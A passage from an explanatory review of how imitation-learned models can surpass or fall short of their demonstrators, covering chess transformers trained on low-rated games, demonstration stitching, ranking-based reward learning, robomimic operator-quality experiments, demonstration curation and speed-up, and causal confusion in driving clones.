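To test the theory, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained three separate 50-million-parameter transformers on human games from the chess site Lichess, with players' ratings capped at 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each game was given as a string of text, without a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and the models learned to predict the next character. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. The researchers had estimated the rating of each level from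 games against Maia, a set of programs that imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The model with a cap of 1500 did not beat its cap.

Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. One would expect this pattern if weak players mostly play sensibly but occasionally blunder, each in their own way.

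The failure at 1500 is harder to explain. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000. Stronger players' errors would then be less scattered, so a vote would remove fewer of them. They show that players' moves did vary less in the datasets with higher caps, but they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Variety is also an imperfect measure of how scattered errors are, because players can vary a lot and still share their worst habits.

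A simpler explanation is that a network of this size, playing from text alone, can't get much beyond 1500 whatever it copies. The models with the two lower caps ended up at about the same level. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

They also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperature. This supports the idea that low temperature removes noise, but it doesn't show that the models beat the people who wrote their training text. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of finding solutions a human expert couldn't devise. In the form-opening example, voting would not produce a 5-step route that nobody took.

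A model that plays like a weak player may still have learned more than its moves suggest. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studied a chess transformer that can imitate players of different levels on request. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts from its internal activity with about 96% accuracy, and the accuracy barely changed with the level it was imitating. But that model could also imitate strong players, so the result may not apply to a model trained only on weak play.

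### Teachers who know different things

The chess theory assumes that every teacher is equally likely to supply the action in any situation. This is false for most collections of human writing, since lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption and distinguish three ways to beat one's teachers: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about a fictional world, so that the language model could not have learned the facts beforehand.

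Skill denoising cancels errors that are scattered across experts. A GPT-2 model was fine-tuned to imitate 100 experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. It answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

Skill selection works even when people outside a field share the same misconception, provided that experts write more often about what they know. It doesn't need a low temperature. Suppose that one clerk gets 95% of travel claims right and 50% of equipment claims, and another clerk the reverse. Each is right 72.5% of the time on an equal mix. If each clerk records 90% of the claims of the type they are good at, a copy that samples will be right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5% of the time. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove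 that the copy can beat both only if

average of [(reward of a − reward of b) × (share of a − share of b)] > 0

where the shares are how much of the data for each situation comes from each expert. In their experiments, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, and it rose as experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. A company that hands out recording tasks at random would lose this benefit.

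*Mixture of Masters* (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of a chess model on the games of individual grandmasters and trained a component to choose among the copies during play. The combined model played better than one made by averaging the copies' parameters, and better than one of the same design whose copies had learned from shuffled games. It played only against Stockfish's lowest level, so the test doesn't show that it could beat any of the grandmasters.

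Skill generalisation means answering a question that no single teacher could. For example, if one expert knows where a composer was born and another knows who is mayor of that town, the model has to combine the two facts to name the mayor of the composer's birthplace. This was much harder. A billion-parameter language model scored 34% on such questions, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. The model's score was 37% when the training text phrased its facts in more varied ways, and letting it write out the intermediate step raised the score to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into selection, because some expert knows the answer to each half.

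All three routes need teachers who differ from one another, but in robotics those differences can also do harm. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) found that the effect of varied movement paths depended on how well the learner had already mastered the task. A large pretrained robot model got worse fairly steadily as the paths in its demonstrations became more varied. Mixing operators of different skill can also waste demonstrations. On one task in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026), a set drawn half from better and half from worse operators needed about 14% more demonstrations than predicted from the value of each group alone.

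### Joining the good halves

Two people can each be good at a different half of a task. Suppose Ana finds a receipt in 3 steps and fills in a form in 9, while Ben takes 8 steps to find the receipt and 4 to fill in the form. Both take 12 steps in total, and both pass through the same screen after finding the receipt. Someone who searched like Ana up to that screen and then filled in the form like Ben would need only 7 steps. Researchers call combining parts of different demonstrations in this way "stitching".

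A copy trained equally on both people will stitch only by luck. If its only input is the current screen, it picks Ana's or Ben's way at random at the start, and again at the shared screen. A quarter of its attempts take 7 steps, half take 12, and a quarter combine the two bad halves and take 17, so the average is still 12. If its input includes its whole history, as it does for many language-model agents, it may not stitch at all. After a search in Ana's style, the most likely continuation is Ana's slow way of filling in the form.

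A learner that sees the penalty for each step can work backwards, using dynamic programming. From the shared screen, the form takes 4 steps or 9, so the best route from there takes 4. The shared screen is 3 or 8 steps from the start, so the best route from the start takes 3 + 4 = 7. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the basis of many RL algorithms, does the same thing gradually. After each step, it moves its estimate for the situation it just left towards the step's penalty plus its current estimate for the next situation. The low estimate for the form can therefore carry back to Ana's search, even though Ana never filled in a form quickly.

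Outcome-conditioned cloning is a simpler method, but it may not achieve the same effect. The policy receives a goal or a desired score as an extra input, which during training is something the demonstrator went on to achieve in the same trajectory. In this example, every recording from the start screen took 12 steps, so the policy has never seen a request for 7 steps at that screen.

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) show in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that more data doesn't solve this problem. They note that "stitching" refers to several abilities, including picking out a rare good path and improving a policy over several rounds, but focus on connecting a start and a goal that never occur in the same trajectory. If no demonstrator ever goes from one to the other, even infinitely many recordings by the same demonstrators won't contain the pair. The usual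 guarantees for supervised learning don't cover such pairs.

The test used recordings of agents moving around simulated mazes, with each agent confined to its own region. The trained policies were then tested on travelling between regions. A popular set of maze benchmarks was unsuitable because most of its test pairs were already in the training data, which may explain why some earlier work had credited cloning with stitching. On the new data, two outcome-conditioned methods struggled. One of them, the Decision Transformer, barely improved with ten times as much data and did not improve with extra layers.

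Relabelling some of the goals did help. For a recorded step, the researchers looked for a similar situation in another trajectory and replaced the step's goal with a later point in that trajectory. This improved success by a factor of up to 2.5, but it requires a way to measure which situations are similar. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead has the supervised learner also estimate its chance of reaching the goal and favour actions that maximise that chance.

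Value-based learning doesn't always stitch either. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that in realistic tasks two trajectories hardly ever pass through exactly the same situation, so the learner has to recognise when two situations are alike. In their tests, agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of a grid to a neighbouring quarter, and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite one. An agent that used TD learning succeeded nearly every time with one box but never with four. With four, it often carried one box ahead of the others, creating arrangements it had never seen in training.

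In an easier test, where all the arrangements were familiar, methods that learn from complete attempts without TD updates could stitch too, and larger networks did better. These networks estimated how good each action was, and the agents collected 500 million steps of their own experience. A clone does neither, whatever its size, so this result is consistent with the finding that extra layers didn't help the Decision Transformer.

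### Working out what the demonstrator was trying to do

Sometimes nobody can write down a reward, but people can still say which of two attempts was better. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such judgements to beat the best demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually one that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal, which ties the agent to the demonstrator's level. The paper's method, T-REX, instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

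1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. Train a network to give each situation a reward, so that the total is higher for the better demonstration in each pair. The loss for a pair is −log [exp(B) / (exp(A) + exp(B))], where A is the predicted total for the worse demonstration and B for the better one.
3. Train an agent by RL to maximise the learned reward.

If the network predicts a total of 2 for the worse attempt and 3 for the better one, the loss is 0.31, compared with 1.31 if the predictions are swapped. In practice, T-REX compares short segments of the demonstrations, which provides many training pairs from a few recordings. It can learn from the situations in those recordings without a record of the demonstrator's actions.

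The ranking makes it possible to outperform the demonstrators. If one simulated robot stumbles forward 2 metres, another 4 and another 6, a reward for distance fits their ranking, and an agent trained on that reward can aim for 20 metres. If people rank 7-step routes above 12-step ones, the network may learn to penalise each step, and RL can then search for a 5-step route that nobody demonstrated.

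Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated walking robots and Atari games, and it often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. In the robot tests, the demonstrations came from agents early in training, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. Human rankings would be less reliable, but T-REX also did well when the rankings were quite noisy. It could also learn from a beginner's successive attempts by treating later ones as better.

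*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the need for a human ranking. Its method, D-REX, clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and ranks the resulting attempts on the assumption that noisier ones are worse. It then runs T-REX on this ranking. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could also significantly outperform the demonstrator.

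They prove that the agent will beat the average demonstration if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > d + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The left-hand side is the demonstrator gap. On the right, ε is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is the discount factor (the weight given to a reward one step later), and d measures how far the agent's behaviour is from the best policy's. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 2, on a scale where a perfect run might score 100. So a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, as long as the learned reward is accurate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a developer can't check it without knowing the true reward.

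Besides demonstrations, T-REX needs rankings, D-REX needs its assumption about noise to hold, and both need an environment where the agent can practise. The noise assumption is reasonable for clumsy demonstrators, since random actions seldom make a walking robot steadier. It is less reliable when demonstrators share a detour. In the form-opening example, a greedy clone of the sixty people who use the menus always takes 12 steps, and a little noise at the first click would sometimes send it to the search box. D-REX would rank that faster attempt lower because of the added noise, and could learn to reward the detour.

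Estimating demonstrators' skill from the demonstrations alone is also unreliable. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) describes an algorithm that estimates each demonstrator's level of expertise by training on its own labels. Some runs give everyone nearly the same level, so the procedure discards those runs and restarts from a new random state. A wide spread of estimates shows that the algorithm has distinguished between demonstrators, but it may still have ranked the wrong ones highest.

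## Robot experiments that vary the quality of the demonstrations

Researchers can avoid having to estimate skill by choosing operators whose proficiency they already know. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded such operators doing the same tasks and trained separate policies on the demonstrations from each proficiency group. Many later studies of demonstration quality reuse their recordings and tests, which are called robomimic.

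### Six operators, three grades

The operators steered simulated robot arms with a smartphone while watching a video stream, sometimes from thousands of miles away. In the Lift task, an arm raises a small cube. In Can, it moves a drinks can into a smaller bin, and in Square, it fits a square nut over a rod. In Transport, two arms pass a hammer between them, and in Tool Hang, one arm assembles a frame and hangs a wrench on it. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each one-armed task. Every task except Tool Hang also has a set of 300 demonstrations from six operators: two experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). For the one-armed tasks, each of the six recorded 50 demonstrations per task, so each skill level supplied 100.

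The researchers trained a plain clone, which sees only the current situation, and a clone with memory, which is a recurrent neural network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

| Operators | Can: average steps per demonstration | Can: plain clone | Can: clone with memory | Square: average steps per demonstration | Square: plain clone | Square: clone with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
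| Better | 143 | 83% | 99% | 185 | 59% | 66% |
| Okay | 181 | 72% | 95% | 265 | 27% | 45% |
| Worse | 304 | 57% | 92% | 357 | 22% | 39% |

The recordings of all three grades end with the task done, even when an inexperienced operator fumbles the nut before fitting it. Measured by success, the recordings therefore contain no demonstrator gap, and the whole shortfall in the table is a copying gap, because the worse operators' behaviour is harder to copy. (Their true success rate may have been below 100%, if failed attempts never reached the dataset.) Measured by time, there is a demonstrator gap, since the worse operators took about twice as many steps as the better ones.

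Memory helped most on long tasks. On Transport, with demonstrations from proficient operators, it raised success from 17% to 71%. People's actions depend partly on what they did a moment ago, and a clone without memory can't represent that dependence. On Tool Hang, memory lowered success from 29% to 19% when the policy received exact object positions, but raised it from 20% to 67% when the policy worked from camera images.

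Memory also changed whether poor demonstrations helped. Adding the worse operators' 100 demonstrations of Square to the better operators' 100 lowered the plain clone's success from 59% to 47%, but raised the success of the clone with memory from 66% to 73%. Adding the okay operators' demonstrations instead raised it to 74%, which is not a meaningful difference from 73% with three training runs per figure. The clone with memory reached 84% when trained on the single proficient operator's 200 demonstrations. So adding poor demonstrations is better than adding none if the learner can handle them, but good demonstrations help more.

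*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* reports that on Square, each of the two worse operators had to grip the nut again in 9 or 10 of 50 demonstrations, while each of the two better operators did so once. Pausing differed less clearly between the groups, at 5% and 11% for the worse operators and 5% and 2% for the better ones. Policies trained on these recordings copied the regripping, doing it in 12% or 19% of their attempts depending on the mix of operators.

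The success rates in robomimic are somewhat inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues tested about forty saved versions of each policy and reported the best. When they instead picked the version with the lowest loss on held-out recordings, the success rate fell by a relative 10% to 100%. Testing forty versions on a physical robot takes too long, so a developer has to choose using a substitute measure such as this loss.

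### Offline reinforcement learning on the same recordings

Offline RL learns from a fixed set of trajectories with rewards attached, without practising. It should do better than cloning if the trouble with cloning is that it ignores reward. Mandlekar and colleagues tested two offline RL algorithms, BCQ and CQL, on human recordings and on machine-made ones. The machine-made trajectories came from saved versions of an RL agent at different stages of its training, most of which never succeeded.

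| Success rate | Plain clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-made | 65% | 71% | 91% | 64% |
| Can, machine-made | 65% | 69% | 75% | 1% |
| Can, six operators | 86% | 100% | 63% | 22% |
| Square, six operators | 53% | 78% | 14% | 1% |

BCQ was the best of the four on machine-made data and far worse than cloning on human data. One reason may be that every human recording ends in success, so a reward for finishing the task differs little between recordings except in how soon it comes. That can't be the full explanation, because the algorithms also struggled on a set designed to make the contrast between success and failure obvious. For that set, an experienced operator made two recordings from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can in the bin and one throwing it out of reach. Keeping only the successful half would have given nearly perfect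 results, since a clone with memory needs only about 100 good demonstrations of this task. Trained on all 200, the clone with memory succeeded 70% of the time, BCQ 45% and CQL 6%. IRIS, which combines memory with estimates of value, did best at 75%.

These algorithms date from 2021, and newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that reward labels alone may not be enough to get an agent past its plateau, and the robots that clearly improved through RL mostly did so by practising.

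### Consistent actions and varied situations

A successful demonstration can be hard to copy. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) defines the quality of a dataset by its effect on the learner. Good data keep the trained policy in situations like those in the demonstrations. The paper traces this effect to two properties.

Action divergence is the difference between the policy's action probabilities and the demonstrator's in a given situation. It depends on the learner, but the demonstrator affects it too. If an operator always picks up the nut by its handle, the policy has one grip to learn. If the operator sometimes grabs the ring instead, there are two grips to learn, with fewer examples of each. Belkhale and colleagues prove that

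difference in situations visited ≤ (1/H) × Σ (H − t) × (action divergence at step t)

where H is the horizon, t runs from 0 to H − 1, and both differences are Kullback–Leibler divergences. The action divergence is an average over situations the policy itself reaches. The weight H − t shrinks as the task goes on, so early inconsistency does the most harm, as early slips do in the quadratic bound.

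Transition diversity is the variety of situations that can follow the same action in the same situation, for example because the arm slips or something knocks it. Up to a point this is useful because the recordings then show how to recover, as they do with injected noise. An operator's shaky hand also takes the arm to unusual positions, but the recording then includes the shaky movements as actions to copy.

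Belkhale and colleagues tested this with hand-written controllers on Square and on a simpler task, steering a point around an obstacle. They added noise either to the physics or to the controller's actions, choosing amounts that made the demonstrations cover the same range of situations. Noise in the physics generally helped, although on Square too much of it lowered success again. When demonstrations were plentiful, noise in the actions gave only moderately worse results than noise in the physics, because random errors average out. With few demonstrations, the results were much worse. Since the range of situations was the same, variety alone can't explain the difference. This matters because a lot of earlier work on collecting demonstrations had aimed simply to maximise variety.

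Too much variety also spreads the data thin. Belkhale and colleagues give a formula for the probability that the next situation falls near one in the recordings:

1 − (1 − erf(ε/2σ)^d)^N

Here N is the number of recorded examples, d the number of coordinates that describe a situation, σ the size of the noise, and ε the largest distance that counts as near. The function erf converts a distance into a probability for bell-shaped noise. With two coordinates and ε equal to σ, ten examples give a probability of 96%. Doubling the noise cuts this to 55%, and getting back to 96% then takes about forty examples.

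The theory did less well when Belkhale and colleagues applied it to the human recordings in robomimic. Demonstration length tracked the operators' grades, but their measure of inconsistency did not. On Square, it was 0.062 for the better operators and 0.061 for the worse ones, whose recordings gave by far the lowest success. The researchers noticed that the worse operators grasped different parts of the nut, and they suspect that measuring inconsistency one step at a time misses choices like this, which have effects over many steps. Inconsistency is therefore a well-supported cause of lower success in the noise experiments, but still only a plausible explanation for the differences between operator grades.

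### Choosing which demonstrations to keep

If some recordings harm the policy, deleting them should help. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, train a policy on everything, let it attempt the task, and estimate each demonstration's effect on the results:

1. Run the policy 100 times in simulation, or 25 times on a physical robot, and score each attempt +1 for success and −1 for failure.
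2. For each action in those attempts, estimate how much more or less likely the policy would have been to take it if a particular demonstration had counted slightly more in training.
3. Multiply these estimates by the attempt's score and average them over all attempts.
4. Delete the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train again.

A demonstration ranks low if it pushed the policy towards actions that ended in failure, however competent it looks.

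The effect of deleting demonstrations depended on the task. On Transport, a version of the method that also penalised erratic demonstrations kept fewer than 100 of the 300 recordings, and the resulting policy beat a published one trained on the full set. On Lift, about 15% of the recordings were enough. On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. Agia and colleagues suggest that deletion helps most in complex tasks that need precision, but Square also needs precision, so the rule doesn't fit their own three tasks very well.

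The operators' grades were an imperfect guide to which recordings were worth keeping. Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with DemInf, the method of *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025), which selects varied yet predictable demonstrations without running the policy. DemInf's sets had the highest human grades, but policies trained on CUPID's lower-graded sets did as well or better.

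Selecting demonstrations by smoothness takes less effort. *Learning from the Best* (2026) uses a smoothness measure from rehabilitation medicine and reports 16% higher success on Transport with 50 of the 300 demonstrations. A related measure of the movement's geometry gave a 20% improvement with half the data on a physical robot pushing a block.

Measures of this kind can also discard demonstrations the robot will need later. In one of Agia and colleagues' experiments, a physical robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. The demonstrators slid the bin into place two thirds of the time, and otherwise picked it up and repositioned it first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, a change that the robot couldn't see and that made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on all the demonstrations always slid the bin and failed every time. DemInf rated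 the pick-up demonstrations lower because they varied more, so its policy also kept sliding the bin. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations and removed many of them, and its policy succeeded 84–88% of the time.

A third method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to tell the policy's successful attempts from its failed ones, then drops the demonstrations that resemble failures (*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, 2025). It couldn't run on this task because the policy had no successful attempts. CUPID's advantage also depended on having attempts with the altered bin, which a developer who filters the data before anyone knows about the change wouldn't have.

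Filtering for tidy movement also tends to remove recoveries, such as a regrip after a fumble, because they make a demonstration longer and less smooth. But that regrip may be one of the few recordings of how to pick the nut up again. *RaC* (2025) instead has people deliberately demonstrate recoveries and corrections as separate skills, in growing numbers. The two approaches can be compatible, since a developer may want fewer accidental fumbles but more examples of recovering from them.

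*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) searches flawed demonstrations for usable segments, one subtask at a time. Heidersberger, Jadav and Lee (2026), in *LOPAL*, go further by scoring the quality of every moment. They tested this on 15 laps of a car-racing game, driven by keyboard, all of which left the track somewhere. Their model learns position, progress along the route and local quality together, then generates a path conditioned on high quality at each stage. Where every lap left the track, it draws a straight line between the nearest good stretches. The model left the track significantly less often than the same kind of model without the quality scores.

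When a physical arm traced a pipe with a probe, the improvement over that simpler model was up to 27%, though the comparison used only six sets of four demonstrations. The method joins the good halves of different demonstrations, which plain cloning does only by luck. It works here because a sensor can detect, moment by moment, whether the probe is touching the pipe, and few tasks have such a convenient signal.

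### Pauses, detours and slow hands

Some of the wasted time that a success rate doesn't measure comes from the equipment. In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that even operators with over 100 hours of practice couldn't work through a robot as fluently as with their own hands. They had no sense of touch and couldn't see parts of the scene, and the robot's arms differed from theirs and responded late. *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by letting the operator trigger a ready-made movement in the middle of a demonstration, and the policy learns when to trigger it. In these cases the interface causes part of the demonstrator gap, so a more skilful person using the same controls could close only some of it.

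A pause that is harmless in a demonstration can make a clone fail. Suppose an operator holds the gripper still above the nut for nine steps to check the alignment, and then lowers it. The scene looks the same at all ten steps, so nine of the ten recorded actions are "stay". A clone without memory that samples its actions will wait nine steps on average, as the operator did. If it always picks the most likely action instead, it will stay there forever. If it outputs the average movement, it will creep downwards at a tenth of the operator's speed.

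*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that one robot policy trained on unfiltered demonstrations idled in 84.9% of its failed attempts. Its actions varied only about a sixth as much in idle situations as elsewhere, so it was repeating the same tiny movements, as one would expect from copied hesitation, rather than wavering between alternatives. The idling rate doesn't show how many failures the idling caused, because a robot may idle after it has already dropped something. Deleting small movements from the data and letting the robot execute more steps between observations prevented pauses but could also hurt performance, partly because operators often use small movements for the precise parts of a task.

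Removing the pauses from a demonstration doesn't remove its detours, such as when an operator carries the can around three sides of the bin. LOPAL handles pauses by measuring progress in distance travelled instead of time, so a stationary arm adds no progress. Its quality scores would penalise a detour only if someone chose a score that counts distance or effort.

### Running faster than the demonstrations

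Playing a policy's movements back faster is the obvious remedy for slow demonstrations, but it often makes the policy fail. In *SAIL*, Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an ordinary diffusion policy at higher speed in simulation, and its success rate on the Square task fell from 83% to 55%. At higher speed, the arm lags further behind its commands, which puts the policy in positions that weren't in its training data, and its successive plans become inconsistent. The motion becomes jerky and the gripper misses. Objects also behave differently. In one simulated task, the arm sometimes threw the can out of the workspace. If the network takes longer to compute the next plan than the robot takes to carry out the current one, the robot has to stop and wait.

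SAIL addresses these problems separately. The policy learns to predict the positions the arm reached during the demonstrations rather than the operator's commands, which were often slightly ahead of the arm. A stiffer controller then follows the predicted positions closely. The policy keeps each new plan consistent with the last one, except when the arm is so far off course that the old plan is misleading. The robot slows down for complex movements and whenever the gripper is about to open or close, and a scheduler keeps it from running out of actions.

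DemoSpeedup changes the training data instead. It first trains a policy on the original recordings and samples many actions from it in each situation. Guo and colleagues assume that the exact movement doesn't matter where the samples vary widely, as when an arm crosses empty space, so they thin out that part of the recording to make the arm move through it in fewer steps. They assume that precision matters where the samples are similar, and speed up those parts less. Then they train a new policy on the shortened recordings.

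| Method and task | Speed-up | Success at original speed | Success after speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL, Lift (simulated) | 4.0× | 100% | 100% |
| SAIL, Can (simulated) | 3.2× | 97% | 92% |
| SAIL, Square (simulated) | 1.2× | 83% | 86% |
| DemoSpeedup, average of 11 simulated tasks | 2.1× | 77% | 82% |
| DemoSpeedup, sorting bottles (physical robot) | 2.8× | 29 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The DemoSpeedup rows are for one of its two types of policy, a transformer that predicts chunks of actions. Shortened recordings have fewer steps, and so fewer chances for errors to compound, which may partly explain why success sometimes rose. Guo and colleagues also point out that very slow recordings change so little from step to step that they are hard to learn from.

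Choosing where to speed up matters as much as choosing how much. On a task in which one arm hands a cube to the other, tripling the speed throughout cut success from 72% to 47%, while DemoSpeedup finished in about the same time and succeeded 81% of the time. But if all the operators hesitate at the same point, the samples there will be similar, and DemoSpeedup could wrongly classify this shared bad habit as precise work.

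In some jobs, a robot that moves too slowly fails. Guo and colleagues had one robot pick bags off a conveyor belt and scan them. When they doubled the belt's speed, a diffusion policy trained on the original recordings succeeded with 7 of 30 bags, while one trained on the shortened recordings succeeded with 27.

SAIL's results on physical robots are harder to judge because the comparison doesn't include the same policy at its normal speed, so we can't tell how many of SAIL's failures came from going faster. With ten attempts at each task, SAIL achieved higher throughput on six of seven tasks than a diffusion policy simply run five times faster. The exception was wiping a board, where SAIL reached its best speed-up, about 3.3×, but succeeded 7 times out of 10 against the simpler method's 9. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the stiff controller works poorly during sustained contact.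 On folding cloth, SAIL succeeded only 3 times out of 10.

Both methods let a robot finish faster than its demonstrators without practice or reward, because an engineer decided that faster is better and built that preference in. They leave the route mostly unchanged, so the can still goes around three sides of the bin, but in less time.

### What the comparisons can establish

When researchers swap one group's recordings for another's and keep the task, the learner and the number of demonstrations fixed, any change in success larger than the variation between training runs is caused by the recordings. But robomimic has only two people per grade, so it is hard to separate lack of skill from personal style. The grades also differ in the length of the demonstrations, their consistency, the fumbles they contain and the range of situations they cover. The added-noise experiments isolate one property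 at a time, but they use artificial demonstrators whose errors follow simpler patterns than people's. Deleting recordings and retraining tests the effect of those recordings directly, though only for that dataset and learner.

Studies that test a copied policy at a higher speed usually don't test the demonstrator at that speed. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) runs an expert policy and its copy at the same speeds, from the same starting conditions. If both fail at double speed, the task is simply harder when done fast. A failure by the copy alone shows a gap between it and the expert that a test at the usual speed would have missed.

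The larger uncertainty is how far these results extend beyond a few tabletop tasks. The Square task appears in the work of Mandlekar, Belkhale, Agia and Ranawaka Arachchige and their colleagues, but three of those four groups used the same recordings from graded operators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The tasks are also short. At normal speed, the simulated robot finishes Can in about 5.5 seconds. Tests on physical robots are longer but few, and 7 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. In robomimic's tests on a physical arm, a single operator recorded all 200 demonstrations of each task, so the operator's grade never varied. The policies trained on these demonstrations succeeded 97% of the time on Lift, 73% on Can and 3% on Tool Hang.

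## Driving studies: copied habits and misread cues, in simulators and on roads

Ordinary cars can record their drivers all day, so developers of driving agents can collect far more demonstrations than the robot researchers had. Their clones still go wrong in two ways. A clone can copy a driver's bad habit, such as rolling through stop signs, which is part of the demonstrator gap. It can also learn to predict the driver's actions from the wrong cue and then fail once it controls the car, which is part of the copying gap. Most of the experiments are about wrong cues.

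### Braking because the brake light is on

Suppose a car's dashboard has a light that comes on just after the driver presses the brake. A camera records the dashboard and the road ten times per second. During one minute the driver brakes once, for three seconds, because a pedestrian steps out. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on agrees with the driver on 598 of the 600 frames. It is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after the driver lets go.

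On the road, the same policy never brakes, because its cue for braking is the light, which comes on only once the policy has braked.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, use a light like this to illustrate the problem in their title. Causal confusion means treating something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause. The light and the braking go together in the recordings because both depend on what the driver did a moment earlier. Once the policy is driving, its own earlier actions control the light, and the pattern no longer holds. In the notation of causal inference, cloning estimates p(action | light), or how often drivers brake when the light happens to be on. A reliable policy needs p(action | do(light)), which is how often they would brake if someone switched the light on by hand.

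This is a form of distribution shift, and it fits the quadratic bound on compounding error. With an error rate of 1 in 300 over 600 steps, that bound allows failure at every step. The errors cluster at the moments when the driver's action changes, a pattern that an average over all frames hides.

de Haan and colleagues tested the effect on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained pairs of policies with the same network on the same machine-made demonstrations. One policy in each pair could also see the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Both policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the policies without the extra cue approached the demonstrator's score, while those with it needed many more demonstrations or never got there. In Pong, the policy with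 the cue was the better predictor and the worse player.

The researchers had planted that cue, so these tests show that causal confusion can happen but not how common it is. For driving, they cite an earlier experiment by other researchers in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two clones, only one of which saw where its car had recently been. The clone with the history predicted the driver better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it covered only about half the distance, and had roughly twice as many collisions and more than twice as many interventions. The result doesn't show which part of the history misled it.

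Recordings alone may not contain enough information to separate causes from by-products, so de Haan and colleagues let the policy experiment. They trained one network with random parts of its input hidden, so that it could act on any of the 2^n subsets of its n inputs. They then tried different subsets in the environment and favoured those that earned more reward. On the two control tasks, this came close to the performance of a policy trained without the planted cue within tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator about selected situations also worked on those tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it was ineffective on the Atari games. The reward-based method was more successful, but it is no longer pure imitation.

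### Cars that stop and never restart

A similar fault appeared in more realistic driving, though no one had introduced it deliberately. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, cloned a program that drove in CARLA, a simulator with realistic graphics. The program received the exact position of every car and pedestrian. The clone received a single camera image, the car's current speed and an instruction such as "turn left". An attempt succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

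Some clones stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. In the recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the clone learns to treat a speed of zero as a reason not to accelerate. The clone can see the traffic light change but gives it too little weight, whereas a robot arm that copies an operator's pause may have no visible cue for when to move.

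More recordings of the same kind made the inertia problem more common. The table compares clones trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving in one town, tested on streets without traffic.

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Ran out of time, 10 hours | Ran out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same town, familiar weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Same town, new weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
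| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The last row's fall from 91% to 55% on empty streets may be partly due to the particular test. The 10-hour clone did much better in the new town when the weather was also new, which should have been harder. Other researchers had noticed the same reversal in this simulator. But in the new town and new weather, ten times as much data also lowered success from 57% to 43% in regular traffic and from 25% to 13% in dense traffic.

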